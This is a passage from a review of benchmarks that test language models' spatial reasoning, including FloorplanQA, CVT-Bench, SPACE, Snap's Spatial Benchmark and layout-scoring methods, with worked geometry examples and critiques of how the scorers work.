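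A tester who wants to measure how well a model tracks changes should therefore add steps and keep the grid small, or give coordinates. Bai and colleagues' scoring of slides is also worth copying. They gave credit for a correct slide even if it started from the wrong position, which separates new mistakes from the consequences of earlier ones.

### Directions that turn with the traveller

Instructions become harder to follow when "left" and "right" depend on which way the traveller is facing. Sidhu and Hockenmaier give the example of a traveller at (0, 0), facing up the *y* axis, who goes "right 2, forward 1". If the directions are fixed to the page, the traveller ends at (2, 1). If the traveller turns to face each new direction, "forward" means further along the *x* axis, and the walk ends at (3, 0).

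The arithmetic is equally simple in both cases, but Llama-8B, a small text-only model, reached the right coordinates 99% of the time with fixed directions and 33% of the time with turning ones. The next table shows how accuracy fell as paths with turning directions grew longer. There were 25 paths of each length.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 100% | 24% | 8% | 8% |
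| Qwen-72B | 100% | 56% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 72% | 68% | 44% |

With a single step, the two kinds of direction give the same answer, so the perfect scores in the first column show only that the models could read coordinates. From the second step onwards, the models often computed the new heading correctly but then moved as if "forward" still meant up the page.

Training Llama-8B on 3,000 examples with written working raised its score on turning directions from 33% to 82%. A high score may therefore mean that a model has seen many similar exercises. Gemini 3 Pro, which made no mistakes on these paths, also handled much longer ones and turns that weren't right angles.

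Gemini did less well on the combined problem mentioned earlier, where it had to follow a path, pick two structures out of a single list of coloured blocks, and say where one was relative to the other from its final position. It scored 0.62 out of 1, on a scale that gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "in front and to the left", a model that says only "in front" earns 0.5. Gemini sometimes confused similar shapes or swapped front and back.

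More steps do not always make a question harder. In the task from Yang and colleagues that asks what is in view after several turns, the right answer is "unknown" if the final turn leads to a direction the observer hasn't faced before. If the turns are drawn evenly from the five angles in the design, this happens in about 48% of two-turn questions but only 25% of five-turn ones. A model that rarely answers "unknown" therefore loses fewer marks on the longer questions, which may explain why LLaMA2-7B, an old model, improved from 5% on two turns to 26% on five. People answered every question correctly. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B with written working, scored 97.9% on two turns and 95.8% on five.

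Very low scores also need checking. For example, on a yes-or-no rotation question from Pan and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 76.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 4.2%. On open questions about rotation, four leading models scored between 0% and 8.3%. Pan and colleagues warn that the yes-or-no questions distort the overall viewpoint score, but leaving them out lowered that score by only three points on average.

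### Seeing one scene from several sides

Moving the observer changes every direction in a description but not the layout. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check whether a model's answers about a scene agree with each other. It has 11,833 questions about 200 scenes, half of them computer-generated tabletops and half real rooms. The model receives each scene from one side and has to say how pairs of objects would appear from other points on a circle around it, or from above. In one version, the model gets no picture, only the objects' names and the rectangles they would occupy in the picture, so it has to infer which objects are closer from the rectangles' positions and sizes.

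Suppose a cup is to the left of a plate and in front of it, meaning closer to the observer. From the opposite side of the table, the cup is to the right of the plate and behind it. If the observer walks only a quarter of the way round, to what was the right-hand side, "left" becomes "behind" and "in front" becomes "left". A model can handle the half-turn by replacing each term with its opposite, but the quarter-turn requires it to exchange the left-right and front-back axes.

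Quarter-turns were the hardest changes of viewpoint. The project's *CVT-Bench Results Dashboard* gives scores by angle for an earlier version with only the tabletop scenes. With text-only input, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 88.6 out of 100 from the original position and 88.7 from the opposite side, but only 68.5 and 68.0 at the two quarter-turns. The scoring penalises both missing and wrong relations. Between 74% and 82% of the wrong pairs of relations that models gave at quarter-turns followed the simpler pattern of the original or opposite view. Only 4% to 8% were equally wrong but didn't follow that pattern.

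Vellamcheti and colleagues then combined all of a model's answers about a scene and checked whether any layout could make them all true. This catches contradictions such as saying that the cup is to the left of the plate when viewed from the front and also when viewed from behind. The table shows results for the tabletop scenes with text-only input, first with one scene in the prompt and then with many. "Possible" is the share of scenes for which at least one layout fitted all the answers.

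| Model | Score, one scene | Score, many scenes | Possible, one scene | Possible, many scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 | 76.7 | 83% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 74% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.1 | 52.4 | 53% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 85.2 | 53.8 | 51% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 17% | 0% |

"Many" means 20 scenes for every model except GPT-5.2, which was given ten because its answers to 20 were cut off, so its results don't show that it handles many scenes better than the others. With one scene, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus had the same score on individual questions, but GPT-5.2's answers described a possible layout much more often. The average score alone doesn't show this difference.

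The test for a possible layout is strict because each scene has up to 70 questions, and a single mistake can make the whole set of answers impossible. It is lenient about missing relations because it counts only those a model gives, so a model that leaves some out is less likely to contradict itself. Answers can also be consistent but wrong. Averaged over all models and forms of input, 46.3% of the tabletop scenes had possible layouts when tested one at a time, but only about 3% had no wrong answers.

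Longer prompts don't fully explain the decline with 20 scenes. The prompts filled at most a third of the models' context windows. In a control with pictures, Vellamcheti and colleagues replaced the other 19 scenes with an irrelevant sentence, repeated to fill the same length, and Gemini's score rose from 69.5 to 88.3. The other layouts and the questions about them seem to have lowered its score. Someone who asks a model about every flat in a building may therefore get better answers by sending one floor plan at a time.

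People also found the task fairly difficult. Three annotators looking at pictures scored 84.9 on a sample of tabletop questions, while the models averaged 79.9.

### Rotating and assembling shapes in imagination

Two groups adapted psychologists' tests of spatial ability for language models and reached very different conclusions. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) ask *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* and begin their answer with "Not yet". Their benchmark, SPACE, has 15 tasks, nearly all in both picture and text versions. The text versions use grids of characters. The researchers chose map symbols that were each a separate token for every model, which avoids one of the problems with grids.

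In the text version of mental rotation, a model is given a flat shape and has to pick a turned copy of it from four options. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 41.9% right, compared with 90% for people and 25% for guessing. It found its way out of only 21.5% of mazes, even when given the whole map. In another test, models were given a tour of the surroundings, then had to imagine standing at one landmark and point to another. The best text score was 30.7%, while people scored 66.7%.

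The models did much better on other tests. GPT-4o scored 98.8% at finding target symbols among distractors, slightly above people, and 93.5% at adding two grids by a rule. An older version of GPT-4, asked to imagine the view from beside another object, scored 67.5% on text, not far below people's 75%, but close to chance on pictures. These models, none of which was a reasoning model, were therefore good at finding and remembering positions in text but usually poor at rotating shapes and planning routes.

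McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, used a task from a 1989 study by the psychologists Finke, Pinker and Farah. A person hears a series of instructions, imagines following them, and names the resulting shape. For example, they imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales adapted 12 of the original puzzles and wrote 48 new ones, so models could not have learned all the answers in training.

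McCarty and Morales gave each of 100 people 15 of the puzzles as recordings and didn't allow them to draw. A separate group of 376 people then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer matched a picture of the intended shape. McCarty and Morales's own ratings made up half of the final score.

| Participant | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
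| o3 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 2.97 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, making a picture at each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 2.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly did better than the average person, though they were far from perfect. McCarty and Morales report that o3 did too, but the evidence is weaker because the *p*-value of 0.0067 is above the stricter threshold of 0.0028 they set to allow for many comparisons. The conditions also favoured the models, which could write out long working while people had to keep the shape in mind.

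The results bear on an old argument about whether people need something like a mental picture to solve such puzzles or whether descriptions are enough. McCarty and Morales argue that the models used only descriptions. The instructions and answers were in words, and GPT-5 improved steadily as it wrote out more reasoning. Making pictures along the way didn't help any of the three models tested with them, and may have made o3 worse. McCarty and Morales also point to people with aphantasia, who report no mental pictures but do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks. The one person with aphantasia in their sample had the fifth-highest score out of 100.

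McCarty and Morales acknowledge that the picture result may only show that image generators are bad at combining shapes. The leading models had also learned from images, so they may have used visual knowledge even when they worked in words. None of the open models, including text-only ones such as Qwen 3, performed as well as people. The study is therefore good evidence that models reasoning in words can do much of a task once thought to need mental pictures, but not that they can learn to do it from text alone.

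The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4o, which did badly at rotation in SPACE, also did badly on McCarty and Morales's puzzles, as did GPT-5 when it wrote out little of its reasoning. The main change is that reasoning models arrived between the two studies. "Not yet" was a fair answer for the models of 2024, but it no longer holds as a general statement about what models can do with text.

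A model's success on a rotation task doesn't reveal how it solved the task. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) describes an experiment with pictures in which models could use a tool to rotate a solid object. With unrestricted use of the tool, they scored 97.5%, but by matching flat views rather than following the object as it turned.

Another approach is to give the model a workspace for storing the layout. *The Missing Root* (2026) adapts a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to build a workspace of objects from a description, move them step by step, and read its answer from the result. In the published examples, the model arranges objects such as a croissant and an umbrella from sentences without numbers and answers the questions correctly. These examples demonstrate the method but don't measure how often it succeeds. The workspace doesn't check for collisions between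 steps, so objects can pass through each other.

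## Asking for measurements on a given plan

Few of the tests above require a model to work out a distance or an area, and none requires it to judge whether a piece of furniture will fit. FloorplanQA, which Rodionov and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers all three. For each question, the model receives the coordinates of a furnished room as JSON and has no pictures, code or other tools. Rodionov and colleagues tested 15 models on all 16,000 questions, eight for each of 2,000 rooms. The newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025.

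Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,800 of the rooms: 600 kitchens, 600 living rooms and 600 bedrooms. A program discarded about a third of the model's attempts for faults such as a sofa blocking a door. The other 200 rooms come from HSSD, a collection of 3D interiors that people designed from real floor plans. Every object in the generated rooms is a rectangle parallel to the walls. Objects in the HSSD rooms can have any shape and stand at any angle, and they average about 12 corners.

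### How FloorplanQA computes and scores answers

A verifier works out every answer from the coordinates.

| Task | What the model has to find | How the verifier finds it | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between the centres of two objects | Computes both centres, then the distance | Within 2% |
| View angle | Angle between north and the line joining two centres | Computes both centres, then the angle | Within 2% |
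| Repositioning | How far an object can slide in one direction | Slides it until the next step would cause an overlap | Within 2% |
| Placement | Whether a new object of a given size fits | Tries positions and rotations | Correct yes or no |
| Visibility | Which objects lie between two others | Draws a line between the two centres | Exactly the right list |
| Free space | Area of unoccupied floor | Merges all the objects and subtracts their area | Within 5% |
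| Largest rectangle | Area of the biggest empty rectangle | Searches over positions, sizes and rotations | Within 2% |
| Shortest path | A route between two objects | Uses a standard route-finding program | See below |

The path task has two scores. The first is whether the path is valid, meaning that it stays at least 15 cm clear of every object. The second is how closely it follows the verifier's route, measured by the Fréchet distance. If a person walked one route and a dog walked the other, both from start to finish without turning back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest lead that could connect them throughout. FloorplanQA allows 0.6 m, which is enough for a small detour but usually not for going round the other side of a sofa.

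The two scores don't always match. In kitchens, 34.2% of Devstral Small's paths were valid but 36.2% were close enough to the verifier's route, so some of the close ones must have hit furniture or passed too near it. In living rooms, 53.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's paths were valid but only 24.7% were close enough. Some of its other valid paths may have been just as short, because the verifier keeps only one route even when a room has two equally short ones.

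Percentage tolerances are strict for small answers. If a cupboard can slide 4 m, an answer can be off by 8 cm, but if it can slide 5 cm, an answer can be off by only 1 mm. Rodionov and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.5% to 5% on six models and found that the scores changed but the ranking didn't.

To check visibility answers on the HSSD plans, the verifier counts an object if the line crosses its bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. A line can cross the corner of a slanted sofa's box without touching the sofa, so a model that uses the sofa's true shape could be marked wrong.

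### Accuracy by task

In the generated rooms, models averaged 75% to 95% on distances and angles, and 60% to 85% on placement, visibility and repositioning. They averaged only 5% to 45% on free space, the largest rectangle and paths, apart from free-space questions about kitchens, where they got about 90% right. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest overall, at 75%. GPT-5 scored 65%, but to save money Rodionov and colleagues limited it to 4,096 tokens per answer, a third of what the other large models had.

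| GPT-OSS 120B | Kitchens | Living rooms | HSSD rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 99.3% | 99.3% | 78.5% |
| View angle | 98.5% | 97.3% | 74.0% |
| Placement | 92.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Repositioning | 85.5% | 89.8% | 60.5% |
| Visibility | 94.2% | 94.0% | 70.0% |
| Free space | 99.0% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Largest rectangle | 62.8% | 28.2% | 9.5% |
| Path: valid | 64.2% | 66.0% | 33.5% |
| Path: close to the verifier's route | 55.5% | 40.5% | 26.5% |

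Every score is lowest on the HSSD rooms. The drop in the first two rows is the most surprising, because finding the distance between two points takes the same short calculation in any room.

### Finding the centre of an irregular shape

The difficulty is in finding the points to measure from. FloorplanQA uses the centroid of each object, the point where a flat cut-out of its shape would balance. A model can find the centroid of a rectangle by averaging the corners, but for most other shapes this gives the wrong point.

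Suppose an L-shaped sofa has corners, in metres, at (0,0), (2,0), (2,1), (1,1), (1,2) and (0,2). Their average is (1,1), the inside corner of the L. The sofa's true centroid is nearer the outer corner, where more of its area lies. The shoelace formula finds the centroid by going round the edges in order. For an edge from (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*₂, *y*₂), it computes *c* = *x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁ and multiplies this by *x*₁ + *x*₂.

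| Edge | *c* | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (2,0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2,0) to (2,1) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| (2,1) to (1,1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (1,1) to (1,2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1,2) to (0,2) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,2) to (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | | 15 |

The area is half the total of *c*, or 3 m². The centroid's *x* coordinate is the total of the products divided by six times the area, or 15 / 18 = 0.83. The shape is symmetrical about its diagonal, so *y* is also 0.83. If a chair's centre is at (4,1), its true distance from the sofa's centroid is 3.17 m. A model that averages the sofa's corners gets 3.00 m, which is 5.4% too short, and FloorplanQA marks it wrong.

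Averaging corners is therefore safe in the generated rooms but not in the HSSD rooms, though it isn't the main cause of the errors. Rodionov and colleagues attribute almost all of the wrong distances to slips in the shoelace arithmetic, such as a wrong sum or division. They also report that the error didn't depend on the number of corners, which is odd if slips build up with every extra edge.

### Answers cut off by the token limit

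Slips explain only part of the fall. Some models also ran out of tokens during the long calculation before they reached an answer, and FloorplanQA counts an unfinished answer as wrong. The table shows the effect on the distance questions in the HSSD rooms.

| Model | Answers cut off | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 32.5% | 98.5% |
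| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 12.5% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 25.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11.0% | 78.5% | 88.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 56.0% | 56.3% |

GPT-5-mini got 65 of its 66 finished answers right, so its low score is weak evidence that it is bad at geometry. GPT-4.1 did miscalculate, since it finished nearly all of its answers and got almost half of them wrong. The scores for completed answers probably overstate accuracy, because models are more likely to finish the easier questions.

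Across the whole benchmark, the limit cut off 51% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 31% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 2% of GPT-OSS 120B's. Part of GPT-OSS 120B's lead may therefore come from its shorter reasoning.

### Counting the same floor twice

Free-space questions can lead to a different error, the double counting seen in the bedroom example. Suppose a table measures 2.0 by 1.2 m and has four chairs, each 0.5 m square, half tucked under it. The table's area is 2.4 m² and each chair's is 0.25 m², for a total of 3.4 m². But half of each chair, 0.125 m², is under the table, so the furniture covers only 2.9 m² of floor. A model that adds the full areas underestimates the free floor by 0.5 m².

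| Room | True free floor | Answer from adding the areas | Error | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 m | 6.1 m² | 5.6 m² | 8.2% | Wrong |
| 5 by 4 m | 17.1 m² | 16.6 m² | 2.9% | Right |

The verifier marks the same mistake wrong in the small room and right in the large one. With this furniture, the mistake passes in any room larger than 12.9 m². A stricter tolerance would catch it more often but would also penalise harmless rounding. The verifier could instead calculate the result of adding the areas and flag any model that gives that answer.

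FloorplanQA allows chairs under tables, lamps on bedside tables and furniture on rugs, so overlaps are common. The average kitchen has 0.52 overlapping pairs, while the average living room has 6.2, most of them involving a rug. Claude Sonnet 4 got 97.8% of the free-space questions right in kitchens and 0.2% in living rooms. The model must have been using a method that fails in nearly every living room, because random errors wouldn't produce so large a difference.

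Adding areas is one such method, but rugs could also explain the errors. Rodionov and colleagues ignore rugs when they compute the largest rectangle, but describe no such exception for free space, and their published prompt doesn't specify whether a rug counts as occupied floor. Many people would say it doesn't, and a model that treated rugs the same way could merge all the furniture correctly and still miss the expected answer by several square metres. GPT-OSS 120B got 83.3% of the living rooms right, so the question was answerable, but a tester can't tell how much of the other models' error came from geometry until the prompt specifies how to treat rugs.

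The sample question for the largest rectangle is even vaguer. It asks for the biggest rectangle that fits "inside the room" and doesn't mention the furniture or say that the rectangle can be rotated.

### Swapping the furniture's names

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on the names of objects, which have no effect on measurements such as how far a sofa can slide. They shuffled the labels in the HSSD rooms, so the shape called "bed" might become "chair", and reworded the question to match while leaving the coordinates unchanged.

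| Task | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositioning | 60.5% → 40.0% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 39.0% → 37.0% |
| View angle | 74.0% → 73.0% | 37.5% → 35.5% | 50.5% → 43.0% |
| Visibility | 70.0% → 77.0% | 45.5% → 44.5% | 70.5% → 74.0% |

With 200 rooms, the fall of 20.5 points for GPT-OSS 120B is too large to be chance. The fall for GPT-OSS 20B is less certain, and Qwen3-235B's score hardly changed. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that models rely on word associations when a question involves movement. They report that, when asked to move a "sofa" that was really a chair, models sometimes looked for furniture that resembled a sofa.

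Some of the lost marks could come from reasonable assumptions about the named objects. A person can push a chair across a rug but not through a wardrobe. If the shuffle gives the wardrobe's outline the name "rug", a model might let the chair pass over it, and the verifier would mark the answer wrong. Shuffling names only among objects that block movement would rule this out. Until someone does that, the result is good evidence that names affected GPT-OSS 120B's answers, but weaker evidence that the model neglected the geometry.

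### What a code interpreter fixes

Rodionov and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 write and run Python code. The table shows its accuracy with and without this tool on 200 HSSD rooms and 200 generated ones.

| Task | HSSD rooms | Generated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 56.0% → 99.0% | 95.5% → 99.5% |
| View angle | 55.0% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 99.0% |
| Visibility | 46.5% → 86.5% | 80.0% → 89.0% |
| Repositioning | 47.0% → 83.5% | 56.5% → 48.0% |
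| Placement | 64.5% → 95.0% | 65.0% → 92.5% |
| Free space | 16.0% → 44.0% | 41.0% → 28.5% |
| Largest rectangle | 7.5% → 3.0% | 12.0% → 11.5% |
| Valid path | 25.0% → 12.5% | 51.0% → 34.0% |

Rodionov and colleagues conclude from the last rows that the bottleneck is reasoning about space, not arithmetic. On the HSSD rooms, though, code raised five of the eight scores to between 83.5% and 99.0%. For distances and angles in particular, GPT-4.1 could evidently identify the right calculation but not do it reliably without code, so arithmetic was the bottleneck there.

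The examples Rodionov and colleagues give of failures on the harder tasks are coding errors. One program had to calculate how far a dishwasher could slide. The right answer was 1.96 m, but the program returned zero because it treated touching another object as a collision. Another program searched too few positions and angles, so it returned an empty rectangle of 5.57 m² in a room that had one of 7.57 m². Someone who understood the room could make either mistake when writing the code.

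The tool test covered only GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released in April 2025, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Both wrote poor search programs, but this isn't enough to show that language models in general lack the spatial understanding to write good ones.

Rodionov and colleagues' second argument is that more computation probably wouldn't solve the problem, because reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones on free space and the largest rectangle but only slightly better on paths. The token limit undermines this argument, because it cut off at least 77% of the path answers from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B Thinking in every type of room. In kitchens, Qwen3-30B Thinking finished only about 15% of its paths, probably the easiest, but 95.5% of those were valid.

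GPT-OSS 120B supports the argument better, because the token limit hardly affected it. It found valid paths in 58% to 66% of the generated rooms of each type, compared with 51% to 62% for GPT-4.1. But on the largest rectangle, extra reasoning helped greatly even without a tool. GPT-5-mini got 61.2% of the bedrooms right, while GPT-4.1-mini got 4.8%. A fair test of the argument would give a current reasoning model both a code interpreter and enough tokens to finish.

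### Directions in three dimensions

Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, published in June 2026, tests newer models. Snap, which makes Snapchat and augmented-reality glasses, wanted to know which models could help build 3D software. Its Spatial Benchmark has 80 questions in seven categories. Some ask for a number, a yes or no, or a set of coordinates. Ten include a file describing a whole scene, and 11 ask for a short list of vector operations in JSON instead of a computed answer.

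| Model | All questions | Linear algebra and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 92.5% | 7 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.0% | 7 of 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.8% | 5 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.5% | 5 of 12 |

GPT-5.5 answered 75 of 80 questions correctly. All five of its mistakes were in the vector category, and it made none on relations, constraints or arrangement. Nine of the 16 models made no mistakes on relations, and nine made none on constraints.

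All 16 models failed two of the vector questions. One asks for a signed yaw, the angle a character must turn horizontally to face a target, with a plus or minus sign for left or right. The other asks for the left strafe vector, the direction a character moves when stepping sideways to the left. Twelve models also failed to find the direction of a ricochet, and 11 failed to find how an object slides along a surface.

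Snap found that extra reasoning didn't help. In earlier runs with reasoning turned up or down, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same either way, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored two points lower with more reasoning. Two points is only one or two questions, so these runs rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Models that already scored about 90% also had little room to improve. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning significantly improved scores on their written scenes, and in FloorplanQA, reasoning models did far better than others on questions about free space. The results probably differ because the questions do, since more reasoning helps with a long calculation but not when a model starts with the wrong idea of which way is left.

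Snap also reports trouble with larger scenes. In one run, five of six models failed a task that asked them to make every panel of an interface visible, without overlaps, while moving only the panels that had to move. They put panels at the wrong depth or moved some that were already fine. Snap's impression is that long scene files make models less reliable, which agrees with the fall that Vellamcheti and colleagues measured when they put many scenes in one prompt.

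### Unstated conventions and demanding scorers

All 16 models got this question wrong, including some that got nearly everything else right. Something must have led them all to the wrong sign, because if each had guessed, the chance of all 16 being wrong would be 1 in 65,536.

One candidate is the convention for the axes, which differs between 3D programs. Lysa's *Coordinate system and math helpers* describes an engine in which *y* points up and a character looks along −*z*. Ambient's *Coordinate system* describes one in which *z* points up and forward is −*y*. In both, +*x* is to the right. Programmers usually find the sideways direction with a cross product, which takes two vectors and returns a third at right angles to both:

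(*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃) × (*b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃) = (*a*₂*b*₃ − *a*₃*b*₂, *a*₃*b*₁ − *a*₁*b*₃, *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁)

| Engine | Up | Forward | Up × forward | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lysa | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 0) | Left |
| Ambient | (0, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Right |

Lysa's axes are right-handed and Ambient's are left-handed, so the same formula gives a step to the left in one engine and to the right in the other. Swapping the two vectors in the formula also reverses the direction. Snap reports that most models put the vectors in the wrong order and returned the vector pointing right instead of left.

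Snap says the vector questions have explicit conventions, and that in the yaw task a positive angle means the target is on the left. That fixes the sign of the answer, but a model also needs to know which axes point up and forward and whether the coordinate system is right-handed. If the prompt gives all of this, the models made a real mistake that would turn a character the wrong way in a game. If it leaves something out, they may have used a different but equally valid convention. A tester could find out by asking each question twice, once with Lysa's axes and once with Ambient's. A model that follows the stated axes should change its formula, while one that repeats a memorised formula will get one version right and the other wrong.

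The scorer is another possible explanation. For questions that ask for a list of operations, it first checks that the list includes certain required steps, then runs the list on test cases. In the six-model run, the most common causes of failure on vector questions were a missing step, a missing final answer block, and a reversed sign or direction. Models most often left out the normalising step, which scales a vector to length 1.

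Leaving out the normalisation is sometimes an error. In Lysa's axes, a character looking 30 degrees below the horizontal faces (0, −0.5, −0.87). The cross product of up with this vector is (−0.87, 0, 0), so the character would step left at 87% of the proper speed if the code didn't normalise the result. If the character looks straight ahead, the length is already 1 and normalising changes nothing, so a scorer that always requires normalisation would reject code that gives the right result. Separate marks for the computed vector, the required steps and the answer format would show which of these a model got wrong.

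*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) measured how much accuracy models can lose when a prompt doesn't define the spatial relations it asks about. Dan gave models the positions and sizes of four to eight simple solids and asked whether statements about them were true, such as whether one would fit through the gap between two others. With text-only input, Claude Opus 5.5 got 96% right, Gemini 3.6 Flash 93% and GPT-5.5 92%. When the prompt also gave a numerical definition of each relation, their scores rose to between 99% and 100%.

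Part of the trouble was that the models applied the word "between" more loosely than CueClash does until the prompt defined it. CueClash counts an object as between two others only if, seen from each of them, it is within 10 degrees of the direction to the other. Five weaker models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-235B, scored only 55% to 63% from the coordinates alone, where guessing would score 50%.

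Dan's questions are much easier than FloorplanQA's, because the model only has to answer true or false and Dan left out the close calls. In the questions about fitting through a gap, the gap is always at least 20% wider or 20% narrower than the object. A model whose measurements were off by 10% could still get most of these right, but it would fail nearly every distance question in FloorplanQA.

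## Asking the model to produce an arrangement

Most questions in FloorplanQA have a single right answer. A request to furnish a room has a huge number, since a bed that works in one corner usually also works a centimetre further along the wall. The tester therefore can't write an answer key and has to decide what makes an arrangement acceptable. A single mistake also matters more. A model that gets one of eight questions about a room wrong still scores seven out of eight, but breaking one rule when furnishing the room may make it unusable.

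*Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) includes a puzzle that shows how much harder rules become to satisfy in combination. The model has to place 50 cubes in a 6 × 6 × 6 grid so that the view along each of the three axes is a full square with no holes. The arrangement must also have no symmetry, so that every rotation or reflection changes it.

Each view has 36 cells, so a solution needs at least 36 cubes. One way to fill all three views with exactly 36 is to number the coordinates from 0 to 5 and fill every cell where *x* + *y* + *z* is a multiple of 6. This works because, for any two coordinates, exactly one value of the third fits. Covering three adjoining faces of the grid would also fill every view, but that takes 6³ − 5³ = 91 cubes. The 36-cube pattern breaks the symmetry rule because swapping *x* and *y* leaves it unchanged, but placing the 14 remaining cubes irregularly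 removes the symmetry.

Many other arrangements also pass. The puzzle comes in six versions, the largest with 24 cells along each side. Without running code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved four of the six, and GPT-5.2 solved two.

### Ways to score a layout

An exact verifier suits the cube puzzle because a program can count the cubes, check each view and try every rotation. It catches a single missing cube, but it enforces only the rules someone has written down. In *Co-DSL* (2026), a language model writes the rules for a room and a solver places the furniture. One bedroom met every rule with a bookshelf directly in front of the door, because no rule covered walking space. Another met its rules but was mostly bare floor.

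A tester can use intersection over union (IoU) to measure how much the model's layout overlaps a reference layout. Suppose the reference is a square of 4 by 4 cells and the model draws it one cell too far to the right. The two squares share 4 × 3 = 12 cells and together cover 16 + 16 − 12 = 20, so the IoU is 12 / 20 = 0.6. If the layout has a second part that the model draws perfectly, the average IoU is (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8.

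IoU penalizes the same error more heavily in small objects: a one-cell shift gives 0.82 for a square of 10 by 10 cells and 0.33 for a square of 2 by 2. Averaging can also hide a serious fault. A picture with five parts scores 0.6 if two are missing and the other three are perfect, which is enough to pass in AM-Bench. Overlap works well when the model has to copy something, but it is a poor measure of open-ended design. A mirror image of a good bedroom may be just as usable, but its furniture may overlap little with the original layout.

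A third option is to ask another language model whether the layout matches the request. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares such judges with checking programs. It uses 13 tasks about rooms and 13 about posters, and a user sorted 100 layouts for each task into acceptable and unacceptable. Panels of models then voted on the layouts, using either a picture or a list of the objects' positions and sizes. In a third condition, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 checking programs for each task, and the programs voted.

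Most of the layouts were unacceptable, so a judge that rejected everything would often be right. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge accepts most of the good layouts and few of the bad ones.

| Majority vote of | Rooms | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Models looking at a picture | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Models reading positions and sizes | 0.49 | 0.21 |
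| Programs written by GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Giving the more reliable programs more weight raised their scores to 0.84 and 0.79. The panels of models accepted some obviously wrong layouts, such as a dining room where some chairs didn't face the long sides of the table, although the request required all of them to.

The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because GPT-5.4 was given about ten labelled layouts and the user's notes on what was wrong with them before it wrote the programs, and the judges apparently were not. The panels also mixed GPT-5.4 with models such as LLaVA, which could have outvoted it. But using only the judge that did best on the labelled layouts helped little, and GPT-5.4 did poorly on its own in another experiment, where a generator could redo a room up to ten times in response to criticism. A person accepted 23.4% of the rooms when nothing checked them, 40.8%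 when GPT-5.4 criticised pictures of them, and 89.6% when the programs supplied the criticism.

People notice faults that no rule covers. One request was for a bedroom with symmetric, identical nightstands. It didn't say they belong at the head of the bed, but most people would assume so. However, human rating is slow, and raters disagree and can miss small errors, such as the 0.2 m overlap between the bed and desk in the earlier example. For a furnished room, a tester would do best to let a program check overlaps and clearances, and to ask people whether the result is a sensible bedroom.

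### Copying a picture and composing one

AM-Bench, which Nedungadi and colleagues released in August 2026, gives its eight text-only models two kinds of drawing task. In both, the model writes code for a canvas of 24 by 24 cells, using six commands for things like rectangles, circles and lines.

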